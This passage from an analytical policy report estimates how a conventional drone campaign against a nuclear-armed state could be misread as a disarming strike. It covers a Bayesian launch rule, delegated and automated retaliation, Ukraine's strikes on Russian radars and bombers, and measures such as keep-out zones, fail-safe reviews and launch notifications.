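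B's staff arrived at 56 per cent when they wrongly counted three linked signs as independent, and at 5 per cent when they counted them as one. Both figures are below both thresholds, so the double counting would not lead to a launch by itself. To justify launching, *D* would have to be a little over 7 at 56 per cent and about 170 at 5 per cent.

But the mistake grows quickly with more signs. If a drone began following B's submarine, and B's staff counted that as a fourth independent sign with a ratio of 5, their estimate would rise from 56 to 86 per cent, well above the 75 per cent threshold. A fifth such sign would bring it to 97 per cent, past the higher threshold too. If all five signs came from the same conventional campaign, the correct figure would still be about 5 per cent.

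The rule allows B only to launch or to wait, but B could also negotiate, retaliate with conventional weapons, or wait an hour and look again. Looking again could be very valuable, because finding no nuclear preparations by A would lower even the mistaken estimate of 56 per cent to about 22 per cent.

The rule also assumes that an early launch would do B some good if the attack were real. If A could destroy B's cities with whatever weapons it had left, an early launch might gain B almost nothing, and *D* would be close to zero. A value of 9 for *F* is also probably far too low. B's leaders might well think that starting a nuclear war by mistake was a thousand times worse than losing missiles by waiting, and then they would need to be 99.9 per cent sure that the attack was real.

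The situation is more dangerous than the rule suggests because the rule omits the possibility that A's leaders are making the same calculation about B. If they see B preparing to fire, they may conclude that they have to strike first, and B may fear that they will. Each side's preparations can then raise the other's estimate of *p*, even if neither side wanted a nuclear war.

### Why dispersal, alert and delegation come first

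The same rule explains why B would take several other steps before launching. By dispersing, B loses 1 unit whether or not the attack is real, and prevents a loss of 50 if it is. So *F* is 1 and *D* is 50 minus 1, or 49. These figures and the ones below are invented, and only the ratio within each row matters.

| Step | *F* | *D* | Belief needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disperse the launchers | 1 | 49 | 2% |
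| Raise the alert | 1 | 24 | 4% |
| Delegate launch authority | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Launch, expecting few missiles to survive | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| Launch, expecting many to survive | 9 | 1 | 90% |

At 5 per cent, B would disperse its launchers and raise the alert. At 56 per cent, it would also delegate launch authority, giving more people the power to fire. With these figures, the double counting changes whether B delegates that authority, but not whether it disperses or launches.

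B might authorise regional commanders to fire only if they lost contact with the capital and had reason to believe that a nuclear attack had begun. A's campaign could easily cut that contact, because one of its targets is a command post that relays orders to B's nuclear units. A commander who was cut off would have to judge alone whether a nuclear attack had begun, much as the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 did in 1962.

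Suppose B delegates authority to eight commanders, and each has a 1 per cent chance of firing by mistake during the war. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one fires is about 8 per cent. A's analysts estimate a one-in-three chance that B's staff would make the double-counting error. A's campaign would therefore have about a 2.6 per cent chance of leading to a mistaken launch in this way, even if B's national leaders never came close to ordering a launch.

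These figures only illustrate the mechanism, since no public data exist on how often isolated commanders would fire by mistake. Physical locks and codes could make the risk per commander much smaller than 1 per cent. An analyst assessing A's plan should find out who in B could fire without new orders, and what would have to happen first. The answers may matter more than an estimate of how calm the leaders would stay.

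### Automated retaliation

A government could also hand part of the decision to a machine. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. According to most accounts, Perimeter looked for signs of a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and then tried to reach the General Staff. If nobody answered, it transferred launch authority to lower-level officers, who could fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Horowitz notes that specialists disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it.

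A system that can retaliate after leaders are killed could give them less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, if they trust it. But a conventional campaign could cut the system's link to the leadership, leaving only its sensors to determine whether a nuclear attack had begun. In a war with many large conventional explosions, those sensors would need to distinguish them from nuclear ones very reliably.

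Horowitz argues that the less confidence a state has in its second strike, the more likely it is to automate its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. A secure state can rely on slow procedures run by people, but one that expects to lose its leaders or missiles within minutes may accept a machine's errors in return for speed. Horowitz suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted than the United States, which declared in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. Autocrats may be further tempted because they distrust their own officers, and automation would leave fewer people who could refuse an order.

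Horowitz gives several good reasons for caution about this argument. Armed forces want weapons that work, leaders want to control escalation themselves, and early accidents could put governments off automation altogether. He also acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to test the claim. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, so Perimeter fits the argument only if insecurity includes fear for the leadership. If that is the right reading, building more missiles would not necessarily make automation less tempting.

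A's campaign could undermine B's confidence within days, but B could not safely design and test an automated system in that time. The main danger is that B would switch on one it had kept in reserve, so A's analysts should ask what B had built before the war.

B might also use automation as a threat. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment in which members of the British Parliament and the public read about a Russian invasion of Estonia. In the scenario, Russia threatened Britain and other NATO countries with nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (2025), claims the effect only for a limited set of circumstances.

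The likely reason is that leaders who have handed over the decision cannot change their minds at the last moment. That makes the threat more believable, but nobody can stop the system if it is wrong. Suppose B announced that its missiles would fire automatically if it lost another warning radar. A might well stop attacking radars. But if one of A's drones had lost contact and destroyed a radar anyway, B's missiles would fire just as they would after a deliberate attack. In terms of the launch rule, B would have decided in advance and given up every later chance to revise *p*.

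The experiment measured how people in Britain reacted to a written scenario. It did not show whether a government would build a dead hand, or whether its opponent would believe it had. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs one to deter an attack on Washington.

### How rarely states strike first out of fear

History suggests that governments rarely attack merely because they expect to be attacked. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined wars between states since 1816 and classified only three as pre-emptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. Reiter argued that the political damage from attacking first usually deters governments, even when they see a military advantage in it.

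This is a reason to start with a low estimate for a deliberate launch by B. The true rate is probably even lower than a count of wars implies, because governments have often feared an attack but held back, and no war followed. None of the three cases involved nuclear weapons, which would make a mistaken attack far worse.

Other differences make the record less reassuring. Reiter studied how wars begin, but A and B are already fighting, so B would not have to worry about being seen as the side that started the war. B's leaders might also have only minutes to decide, while the governments in Reiter's cases had days or weeks.

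China's intervention in Korea is the closest parallel, because China was responding to a conventional campaign already moving towards it, and American officials had dismissed the danger. But China responded by sending soldiers, and B could likewise respond with conventional forces by attacking the bases from which A launches its drones. If B was wrong about A's intentions, it would still have a chance to stop.

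## Checking the judgement against strikes on Russian nuclear-capable forces

State A's campaign is invented, but Ukraine has attacked real targets of the same kinds. Its drones have damaged a radar that warns Russia of nuclear attack and destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, has not responded with nuclear weapons. That is reassuring about a campaign like A's, but how reassuring depends on how far each attack got along the chain and why it went no further.

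### The radar strikes of May 2024

In late May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two stations in Russia's network of missile-warning radars. The first, at Armavir, east of Crimea, has two radars with a range of about 6,000 kilometres, according to RFE/RL's *Satellite Photos Show Ukrainian Drone Strike Damaged Russian Radar Station* (2024). A satellite image from 23 May showed serious damage to the radar facing southwest. The War Zone's *Strike on Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is a Big Deal* described the attack as apparently the first of its kind on Russia's strategic defences. On 26 May a drone flew about 1,800 kilometres to the second station, near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, reports signs of fire around the site but no visible damage to the radar.

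A Ukrainian official gave a conventional reason for the attacks, saying that military intelligence had struck the stations to make it harder for Russia to track Ukrainian forces in the south, according to Anchorage Daily News' *US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations* (2024). An American official replied that neither station had supported Russia's war.

Geometry mostly supports the American view. Because the Earth curves, a radar near the ground cannot detect anything at distance *d* that is lower than about *d*²/2*R*, where *R* is the Earth's radius. Crimea is about 500 kilometres from Armavir, so the radar there cannot detect anything over Crimea below about 20 kilometres. Pavel Podvig, who directs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, gave the same figure in a post that Charter97's *Ukraine Breaks Through Russia's Nuclear ‘Shield’* reproduced. Drones fly far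 below that height, but the American ATACMS ballistic missiles that Ukraine had begun firing in April climb above it, so the radar could have given some warning of those.

Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, suggests that this may be why Ukraine attacked Armavir, but points out that the missiles had little trouble getting through while the radar was working. Orsk is too far away to help Russia in Ukraine. Armavir was therefore a dual-use target with a small conventional role, and Orsk had almost none. A Russian officer would have had trouble finding an innocent explanation for the Orsk attack.

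### How Moscow and Washington reacted

Acton thinks the strikes probably did little to weaken Russia's ability to detect an attack, because its warning system has some redundancy. The greater worry was that Russian leaders might fear more attacks, since Ukraine had shown that it considered such radars legitimate targets. They might also suspect that Washington had ordered the strikes to prepare for a nuclear war. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator, had already speculated in public that the United States might have directed them.

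Washington told Kyiv that it was concerned. An American official said Russia could think that its deterrent was under attack and that it had become less able to detect a nuclear strike. The press reported these remarks within days, which may have helped show Moscow that Washington disapproved. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows how officials there interpreted them.

Russia said little at first. On 3 June Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, warned of an "asymmetrical response" and accused the United States of irresponsibly failing to prevent the attacks. Russia did not visibly change its nuclear posture. Another government might have reacted more strongly. Acton recalls that the first Trump administration explicitly threatened that it might use nuclear weapons if someone attacked American warning radars.

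### The raid of 1 June 2025

A year later Ukraine attacked the bombers themselves. Its security service, the SBU, smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and launched them from cargo trucks near air bases. The operation, called Spider's Web, took 18 months to prepare. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* lists four bases that the drones struck: Belaya in Siberia, Olenya in the far north, and Dyagilevo and Ivanovo closer to Moscow. Meduza's *Untangling Operation ‘Spiderweb’* cites reports that another truck caught fire before it reached the Ukrainka bomber base in the far east.

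Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, and President Zelensky said 34 per cent of Russia's bombers that carry cruise missiles had been damaged. Independent counts are lower. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) combines officials' statements with image analysis and finds that about a dozen aircraft were destroyed, all at Belaya and Olenya. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* cites a higher figure from the defence analysts Janes, but that figure includes aircraft that were only damaged.

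| Who counted | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| Ukraine, first statement | 41 hit |
| Ukraine, later statement | At least 13 destroyed |
| Janes | At least 22 destroyed or heavily damaged |
| Liang | 12 destroyed: seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers, one An-12 cargo aircraft |
| American officials | About 10 destroyed |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a loss. At Olenya, for example, the drones destroyed four bombers and damaged four others, according to The Barents Observer's *Northern Fleet deploys anti-drone nets over nuclear submarines*.

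The seven Tu-95MS bombers matter most for the nuclear balance. CSIS puts Russia's strategic nuclear bomber force at roughly 65 aircraft, so Russia lost about 11 per cent of it. But Russia has about 700 strategic missiles and bombers in total, including missiles on land and in submarines, and the seven aircraft were about 1 per cent of these. Even if Ukraine had destroyed all 41 aircraft in its claim, and all had been strategic bombers, Russia would have lost only about 6 per cent of the total.

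### What the pilots did and what the software did

Accounts of the raid disagree about how autonomous the drones were. CSIS says they found and struck their targets independently, using AI trained to recognise Russian aircraft. Podvig told Meduza that the drones' operators had reportedly chosen the targets. The drones were first-person-view models, which a pilot normally steers by watching video from the drone's camera, and the SBU controlled them over Russia's mobile phone network.

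Both accounts could be partly right. Pilots might have picked an aircraft and let software guide the last part of the flight, or software might have taken over when the connection failed. In the first case the drones would not have been autonomous weapons. Until better evidence appears, an analyst should treat the raid as a test of piloted drones with some help from software, which makes it weak evidence of how Russia would react to weapons that choose their own targets.

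The raid is an even weaker test of AI reconnaissance. The bombers stood in the open at known airfields, and Podvig said that "a person sitting on a hill with binoculars" could have confirmed that they were there. The radars were even easier to locate, since they are large, fixed buildings. Ukraine didn't have to find anything that Russia was seriously trying to hide, so the two attacks gave Russian leaders little reason to think their mobile launchers had become easier to find.

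However, Russia does seem to take automated recognition seriously. Trevithick (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Ballistic Missile Submarines Are Now Cocooned In Nets*, reports that in 2024 Russian forces at Novorossiysk, on the Black Sea, painted the outline of a submarine on a pier and built a fake conning tower there. This was part of a wider effort to confuse weapons that identify targets by matching them with stored images.

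### Why Russia did not use nuclear weapons

Podvig explains that Russia would retaliate after a nuclear attack mainly with ballistic missiles on land and in submarines, while bombers have "at best a supporting role" and are more useful for displaying power. The raid therefore did not endanger Russia's ability to retaliate, and Podvig rejected the idea that Russian doctrine could justify a nuclear response to it. Missile Matters adds that Russia probably never expected its bombers to survive a full-scale nuclear war, because they are soft targets on a small number of bases and take a long time to get into the air.

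*Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025) also argues that Russia had in practice turned the bombers into conventional weapons by using them to fire cruise missiles, first in Syria and then in Ukraine. Russian leaders therefore had an obvious explanation for the raid other than a disarming strike. State B would have a similar explanation for the loss of its air-defence radars, but a less convincing one for a drone that followed its missile submarine.

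Podvig also thinks Ukraine deliberately targeted only bombers that had taken part in attacks on it. Ukraine apparently left alone the Tu-160, a newer bomber that Russia had reportedly not used against it. Podvig suspects that after the radar strikes Washington hinted to Kyiv to be careful with certain targets. But the evidence for restraint is mixed. Ukraine claimed to have attacked some Tu-160s, although Liang found no sign that it had destroyed any, and Podvig acknowledges that Ukraine may have tried to hit other bases and failed. If the burning truck was on its way to Ukrainka, some of the apparent restraint was accidental.

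Ukraine's lack of nuclear weapons probably mattered too. Ukraine could not have followed the raid with a nuclear attack, so Russia had to fear one only if it thought the United States was involved. CSIS finds that Moscow has reacted mildly when Ukraine hit nuclear-capable systems with its own drones, including when it destroyed Tu-22M3 bombers in July and August 2023. Russia reacted more strongly when it saw Western support, as when it fired the Oreshnik missile in November 2024 after Ukraine had used Western missiles against conventional targets in Russia. This suggests that Moscow may care more about who is behind a strike than about what it hits. But Spider's Web does not fit the pattern well, because Russian officials alleged Western support for that raid too and made no comparable nuclear signal.

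Russia could also look for signs of a wider attack. Ukraine had not blinded the satellites that watch for American missile launches, and Russia would have had a reasonable chance of noticing large American nuclear preparations. B might not have that reassurance, because the state attacking its radars, A, would also be the one whose nuclear forces it needed to watch.

Putin told President Trump that Russia would respond to the raid. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, writes in Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* that Russia responded by attacking Kyiv with 400 drones and 40 missiles. The attack was not much of an escalation, because Russia had sent 472 drones against Ukraine the night before the raid.

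### New bases, nets and further strikes

Russia had started changing where it kept its bombers before Spider's Web. For many years it based them mainly at Engels, about 800 kilometres from Ukrainian-controlled territory, and at Ukrainka. Ukrainian drones damaged at least two Tu-95MS bombers at Engels in 2022 and hit a cruise-missile store there in March 2025. According to Starchak, Russia then moved some bombers to Belaya and Olenya, the bases where Ukraine destroyed aircraft three months later. Russia had few alternatives, since only four of its airfields were suitable as permanent bases for these bombers. It had also failed to build shelters. A few days before the raid, the defence minister saw a model of a Tu-160 shelter, a half-open fabric hangar that would not have stopped the drones.

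Russia moved bombers again after the raid. A Ukrainian Air Force spokesman said in November 2026 that it was relocating them to avoid further strikes. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Strikes Put Russia’s Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run* quotes him as saying the bombers can fly back to European Russia within half a day and prepare for another attack. Officers watching only the movement could therefore mistake a bomber's return for preparation for a larger attack.

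Russia has also started to protect submarines in port. In May 2026 nets appeared over submarines at Rybachiy, a Pacific base 7,400 kilometres from Ukraine. Most of Russia's newest missile submarines are based there. A photograph from later that month showed nets over two missile submarines at Gadzhiyevo in the far north. One of them had left active service in 2020 and probably had no weapons on board. Kristian Åtland, a Norwegian defence researcher, told The Barents Observer that missile submarines remained unlikely targets and that the nets were probably a precaution.

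Ukraine meanwhile kept attacking forces with some nuclear role:

- In February 2026 it fired cruise missiles at the Votkinsk plant, which builds intercontinental missiles as well as short-range ones that Russia often uses against Ukraine, according to Kyiv Independent's *Drone strikes Russian ballistic missile factory over 1,300 km from Ukraine's border*.
- In July and August 2026 its drones disabled two more Tu-95 bombers at Engels. Russia has not built any since 1992, as UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Knocks Out Two of Russia’s Irreplaceable Tu-95 Strategic Bombers* notes.
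- In August and again in November 2026 it struck Savasleyka, a base for fighters that launch the Kinzhal, a missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. Ukraine said the November strike hit five aircraft, according to Cole, in *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets*.

Some strikes are less relevant than they look. In November 2026 drones hit three radar sets near the Baltic port of Ust-Luga. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Struck Three Radar Stations That Provided Air Defense* (2026) identifies them as equipment for tracking aircraft, cruise missiles and drones, so they were not early-warning radars like the one struck at Armavir. In December 2025 Ukraine said it had used underwater drones to disable a missile-carrying submarine in a Black Sea port. Reuters reported that Moscow denied any damage. Russia's submarines there are attack submarines, which are not part of its force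 for nuclear retaliation.

### Was a red line crossed?

Mark Massa and Kroenig had argued in 2021 that analysts worry too much about such attacks, and Massa saw the raid as confirmation. Within days, he wrote for the Atlantic Council that it was exactly the sort of attack that should have met Russia's lowered threshold for nuclear use, yet Russia had not used nuclear weapons. But he added that a state might still use them to stop a campaign that threatened unacceptable losses, such as a large part of its arsenal.

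CSIS also thinks the raid met the condition in Russia's doctrine covering attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response. Podvig disagrees. The dispute depends on how much disruption the condition requires, but losing 1 per cent of Russia's missiles and bombers seems unlikely to disrupt its response. The damage to the radar at Armavir arguably came closer to meeting the condition.

Gottemoeller accepts that Russia was cautious but is less reassured by it. Russia had warned that it might respond with nuclear weapons, and Ukraine attacked anyway. Gottemoeller argues that empty threats either weaken deterrence or create "unbearable pressure to escalate to nuclear use". Russian leaders might eventually decide that they had to do something drastic to make their warnings believable again. Gottemoeller adds that when Putin considered using nuclear weapons in 2022, advice from Russian commanders and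 pressure from the Chinese and Indian leaders seem to have helped prevent it. Another government under attack might not receive such advice or pressure.

Luck may have played a part as well. A critic quoted in Countercurrents' *Why June 1 Attack on Russian Bombers Has Raised Short and Long* (2025) called it fortunate that Ukraine had not destroyed a large portion of the bomber force, which the critic believed was Ukraine's goal. A more successful attack would still have left Russia with most of its missiles, but it would have been a much greater humiliation, and leaders respond to humiliation as well as to the number of weapons they have left.

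Ukraine has carried out at least 12 attacks on Russian forces or factories with a nuclear role, and none led to nuclear use. This counts the strikes on Engels in 2022 and 2025, those on the Tu-22M3s in 2023, the two radar attacks, Spider's Web and the five attacks of 2026 listed above. If each attack had carried a 20 per cent risk of nuclear use, the chance that none would lead to it would have been about 7 per cent. If each had carried a 1 per cent risk, the chance would have been about 89 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence against a high risk but very weak evidence against a small one. It is weaker still because the same leaders decided how to respond each time, in the same war, so the attacks were not independent tests.

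Massa is right that such attacks do not automatically lead to nuclear escalation. But 12 cases without nuclear escalation cannot rule out a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, and that risk would be far too high to ignore.

### Where each case stopped

| Link in the chain | Radar strikes, 2024 | Spider's Web, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The attack hits things that nuclear forces depend on | Yes: it damaged a warning radar | Yes: it destroyed nuclear-capable bombers |
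| Leaders conclude that the attacker can find their arsenal | No sign of it | For parked bombers only |
| They read the attack as a disarming strike | No sign of it, though some suspected Washington | No sign of it, though some suspected Western help |
| They fear losing their weapons before they can use them | No sign of it | For bombers, but probably not for the whole arsenal |
| They disperse, raise the alert, delegate or launch | Verbal warnings | Moved bombers; no known nuclear alert |

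The radar strikes established only the first link, because Ukraine damaged something Russia might need in a nuclear war but did not reveal an ability to find Russian missiles. Russia's suspicion of the United States was the most dangerous part of the case, because those radars exist to detect an American first strike.

Spider's Web established only part of the second link. It showed that Ukraine could find and destroy bombers thousands of kilometres from the front, but Russia's missiles are much harder to destroy.

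Russia still dispersed its bombers, which is a response from the last link of the chain. It had reason to do so without believing in a disarming strike, because it wanted to keep using the aircraft against Ukraine. A state can therefore take the milder steps in the last link without going through the earlier ones. If B moves its launchers during A's campaign, A's analysts should not assume that B has misread the campaign. They also should not assume that B has taken no precautions just because it stays calm in public.

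All the entries marked "no sign" depend on what outsiders could observe. Russian leaders may have been more frightened than they admitted. As with Able Archer, the Russian records that could show whether they were will probably stay closed for decades.

### What the cases leave untested

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia has lost only a small part of its very large arsenal to Ukrainian attacks. These attacks have not threatened missile submarines at sea or any significant number of land-based missiles. Missile Matters expects that destroying a missile submarine in port would cross a much more important threshold for Russia than destroying bombers did. Attacks on Israel are also a limited comparison. Israel made no nuclear threats when Iran targeted the reactor that produces Israel's plutonium in March 2026, but Iran, like Ukraine, could not have followed up with nuclear weapons.

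A war between two nuclear-armed states would be a better test. In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought their most serious conflict since 1999, which outside governments helped to end quickly. Korda's warning about strikes on nuclear-related military sites suggests that the first link in the chain was present. But public accounts contain little about what those strikes did to either country's nuclear forces or how its leaders interpreted them, so it is unclear whether the later links were present too.

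The Russian cases are most useful to State A for judging how B would respond to the loss of a single launcher. If A's drones destroyed one of B's nuclear launchers by mistake, B would lose 1 per cent of its missiles, about the same share of its strategic force as Russia lost in Spider's Web. A's analysts can reasonably expect B not to use nuclear weapons in response, especially if A has an obvious conventional reason for the attack.

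They should be much more careful about the long-range radar. Russia could lose the use of one radar at Armavir and still have others, but without its radar B would have no second sensor to check a satellite alert. A could also follow its drones with nuclear missiles, which Ukraine could not. Russian leaders never had to interpret the loss of their only long-range radar, drones over their launchers and attacks on their silos' air defences, all at once and from a nuclear-armed opponent. The Russian record therefore gives A's analysts little reason to lower their one-in-three estimate that B's staff would treat those signs as independent.

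## Choosing measures that make a misreading less likely

State A cannot count on State B's leaders reacting as calmly as Russia's did, but it can change what they see. State B can change how its staff interpret what they see, and the two governments can agree on some limits before a war starts. Most of these measures require someone to give up a military advantage, so it matters which step toward a misreading each one makes less likely.

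### What the attacker can do alone

The attacker has most control over the first link, because it chooses what to hit. A could take all eight named targets with a nuclear function off its list, but sparing some would hamper its attack much more than sparing others. If A spared the long-range radar, B could keep tracking A's reconnaissance satellites, but B would also keep its only means of checking a satellite alert. Sparing the six air-defence radars that cover nuclear forces would hamper A more, because its aircraft would have to avoid a large part of B.

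Exclusions fail if A does not know that a target serves nuclear forces, as might happen with the shared command post. A government may also decide that such a target is worth the risk. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. He writes that India launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan.

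Drones with orders to attack a whole class of launcher need a geographic boundary instead of a list. Shugart recommends defining zones that armed uncrewed systems must stay out of. *AI and International Stability* (Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, CNAS, 2021) makes a similar proposal, but notes that states may refuse limits in disputed territory because accepting them could weaken their claims. Nobody disputes that the forests belong to B, so that problem does not arise here. A could keep its drones out of the forests around B's nuclear garrisons, and would probably avoid most of B's nuclear launchers without knowing where each one was. The ban should cover searching as well as attacking, because a drone that only searches can still alarm B.

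Any such boundary also creates a sanctuary, because B could move conventional launchers into the closed forests and fire at A's bases from there. B would also benefit from mixing its nuclear and conventional forces more closely, and China already finds that such mixing helps protect its conventional missiles.

A could reduce this problem by attacking launchers in the closed forests only after they had fired. B puts one missile on each vehicle, so a launcher that has just fired a conventional missile is not carrying a nuclear one. A would give up the chance to destroy those launchers before they fired, and could lose aircraft and lives as a result. But it would not have to leave them alone for the rest of the war.

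A could also address the third link by spreading its strikes over time. If it never put more than two of the six radars covering nuclear forces out of action at once, B would have less reason to think A was clearing a path to the silos. However, A's aircraft would face working air defences for longer, and the slower pace might not reassure strategists who already expect an attacker to destroy nuclear forces one by one.

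If A can recall its drones, it can stop them from repeating a mistake, though drones that can be recalled may be less useful under jamming. Crewed forces can be hard to recall too. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought before news reached them that their governments had made peace. Shugart suggests giving uncrewed systems a way to signal that their owner has lost control of them. That could help B tell a stray drone from an ordered attack, but only if B believed the signal, which A could also fake to disguise an attack.

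### Making restraint visible

Telling B what A is not attacking would do little on its own to weaken the third link. A state planning a disarming strike would have good reason to give the same assurance, so that B would leave its launchers in their garrisons. The assurance is therefore about equally likely whether or not A is planning such a strike, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

A's actions are better evidence. Suppose a state planning a disarming strike would leave the long-range radar alone for the first two weeks half the time, perhaps to save that attack for the last hour, while A, if it planned no such strike, would always leave the radar alone. Two weeks without an attack on the radar would then halve the odds that A is planning a disarming strike, and a 5 per cent belief that it is would fall to about 2.5 per cent.

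B cannot check promises about software, but Shugart notes that an opponent can often observe where an uncrewed system is, how it moves and whether it is armed. A should therefore promise, for example, that no drone will cross a particular river, rather than that its drones can recognise nuclear launchers. But B needs working radars to see where the drones are, so if A destroys all the radars nearby, B can no longer check that A is keeping its promise.

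A detailed promise also reveals intelligence. If A named the six radars it was sparing, B would learn that A had worked out their purpose, and B could then use them more for conventional operations. Promising to spare an area would reveal less. Breaking a promise may also be worse than never making one, because Shugart warns that the other side may treat the violation as a justification for escalating.

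### What the attacked state can do alone

B can weaken the fourth link, the fear of losing its weapons, by making more of them likely to survive. Decoys and disguised vehicles help, and so would a second submarine at sea. If each submarine had a 0.91 chance of surviving, independently of the other, B could be more than 99 per cent sure of keeping at least one. A second submarine would take years to build, so B could not add one during a crisis.

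Some protective measures, such as B's use of one vehicle for both kinds of missile, make a mistake more likely. A distinctive vehicle would help A avoid the nuclear launchers, but it would also help an attacker find them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) describes such trade-offs as typical of the measures states can take alone. It cites China's new early-warning system, which could let China launch its missiles before an attack destroyed them, but might also register an American missile test as an attack.

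An additional source of warning helps at the third and fifth links if it fails for different reasons from the first. If a satellite and a radar each had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on a given night, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one night in 10,000. If the same faulty software interpreted both, they could be wrong together almost one night in 100. B would have to pay for separate equipment and separate analysts, and might try to save money on the analysts.

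B can also adopt procedures that delay a launch decision. Waiting is much less risky against drones than against ballistic missiles, so B could set separate rules for slow and fast weapons. It could require a day's wait and a second source of warning before treating any drone attack as the start of a disarming strike. This rule would fail if A used drones to destroy B's warning system and then followed them with ballistic missiles.

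More broadly, Kimball recommends that nuclear-armed states move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation and agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. If B really held to such a policy, it would have no reason to fire nuclear weapons because of drones alone. A state that relies on nuclear weapons to make up for weak conventional forces would find this much harder to accept than a state with strong ones.

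### Fail-safe reviews

Before a war, B could look for weaknesses in its own procedures through a nuclear fail-safe review, a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new reviews that cover AI. Its author, Isabelle Williams, argues that AI may have undermined some assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test the technology adequately.

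Williams is concerned with more than launch systems. AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and advice to commanders, so it can influence how leaders interpret a warning. The most useful test for B would be to give its software and staff the records of an ordinary air campaign and see what probability of a disarming strike they reported. If they reported 56 per cent when the right answer was 5 per cent, B would have found the double counting in peacetime.

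The main drawbacks of such a review are the expense, the embarrassment and the risk that its findings leak to an opponent. It can also become outdated quickly, because the next software update may introduce a new fault. Military organisations have good reason to resist outsiders, but the people who run the system would be more likely to miss assumptions that they all share.

### Keep-out zones around satellites

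Some measures need both sides to take part. The most detailed proposal, from the Carnegie report by James Acton, Thomas MacDonald and Pranay Vaddi, is for China, Russia and the United States to keep their satellites in high orbits at least 700 kilometres from one another's. These orbits, at around 36,000 kilometres or more, contain many of the satellites that warn of missile launches or carry nuclear orders.

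Ground-based weapons pose less of a threat to satellites at that height, because a missile would take hours to arrive and the target might have time to move. A satellite already stationed nearby is more dangerous. But states also reposition satellites for ordinary reasons, and in a war the owner of an early-warning satellite might mistake such a manoeuvre for the start of an attack.

Under the proposal, a state could still move a satellite through another's zone if it gave 24 hours' notice, moved only one at a time and stayed at least 250 kilometres away. A satellite that broke the rules would take about a day to travel the 700 kilometres if it used fuel efficiently. It could make the trip in six hours if it used as much fuel as a communication satellite normally uses in a year to hold its position. Each state would therefore want to check the space around its satellites every two or three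 hours.

The measure would take fairly little effort. In January 2021, only seven satellites in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator, would have had to move. The three governments would exchange confidential lists of the satellites they wanted to protect, and could use the telescopes and radars that already track objects in space to verify compliance.

Keep-out zones address the first and third links by preventing accidental threats and making hostile ones easier to recognise. They cannot stop a determined attacker, but in *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits* (Defense One, 2021), Acton and MacDonald say the zones would give the target time to escape. China would be particularly interested in them, since it appears to have few early-warning satellites. But Acton and MacDonald think such zones would be almost impossible to negotiate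 during a war, when states would need them most.

### Limits on following submarines

States could also agree to keep underwater drones away from missile submarines, which would weaken the second link. An agreement would work best near ports, where a submarine is easiest to find. If each drone could cover 4 kilometres, A would need two to watch an 8-kilometre-wide exit from B's submarine port. If the drones had to stay at least 200 kilometres from the port, A would need almost 160 to watch a semicircle about 630 kilometres long.

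A would lose early notice of attack submarines that leave the same port and threaten its ships. Cheating would also be hard to detect, because satellites can't track underwater drones. B would have the best chance of detecting the drones near its own coast, where it could lay seabed sensors. But it might hesitate to accuse A, because an accusation would reveal how well those sensors worked.

### Notifications and hotlines

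Announcing missile tests and space launches in advance makes false alarms less likely. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi propose closing gaps in the existing notification agreements and adding a channel between China and the United States. The purpose is to stop states misinterpreting the launches they detect. This measure needs no verification system, because Russia and the United States can already detect launches and China is rapidly acquiring the ability.

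The obstacles to launch notifications are mostly political. Chinese officials may worry that notifications would help foreign intelligence services watch the tests, or would invite pressure for further arms control. But China announced its missile tests in advance during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. Notifications could keep B from seeing an unrelated rocket launch as another alarming sign, though they would not explain A's drones.

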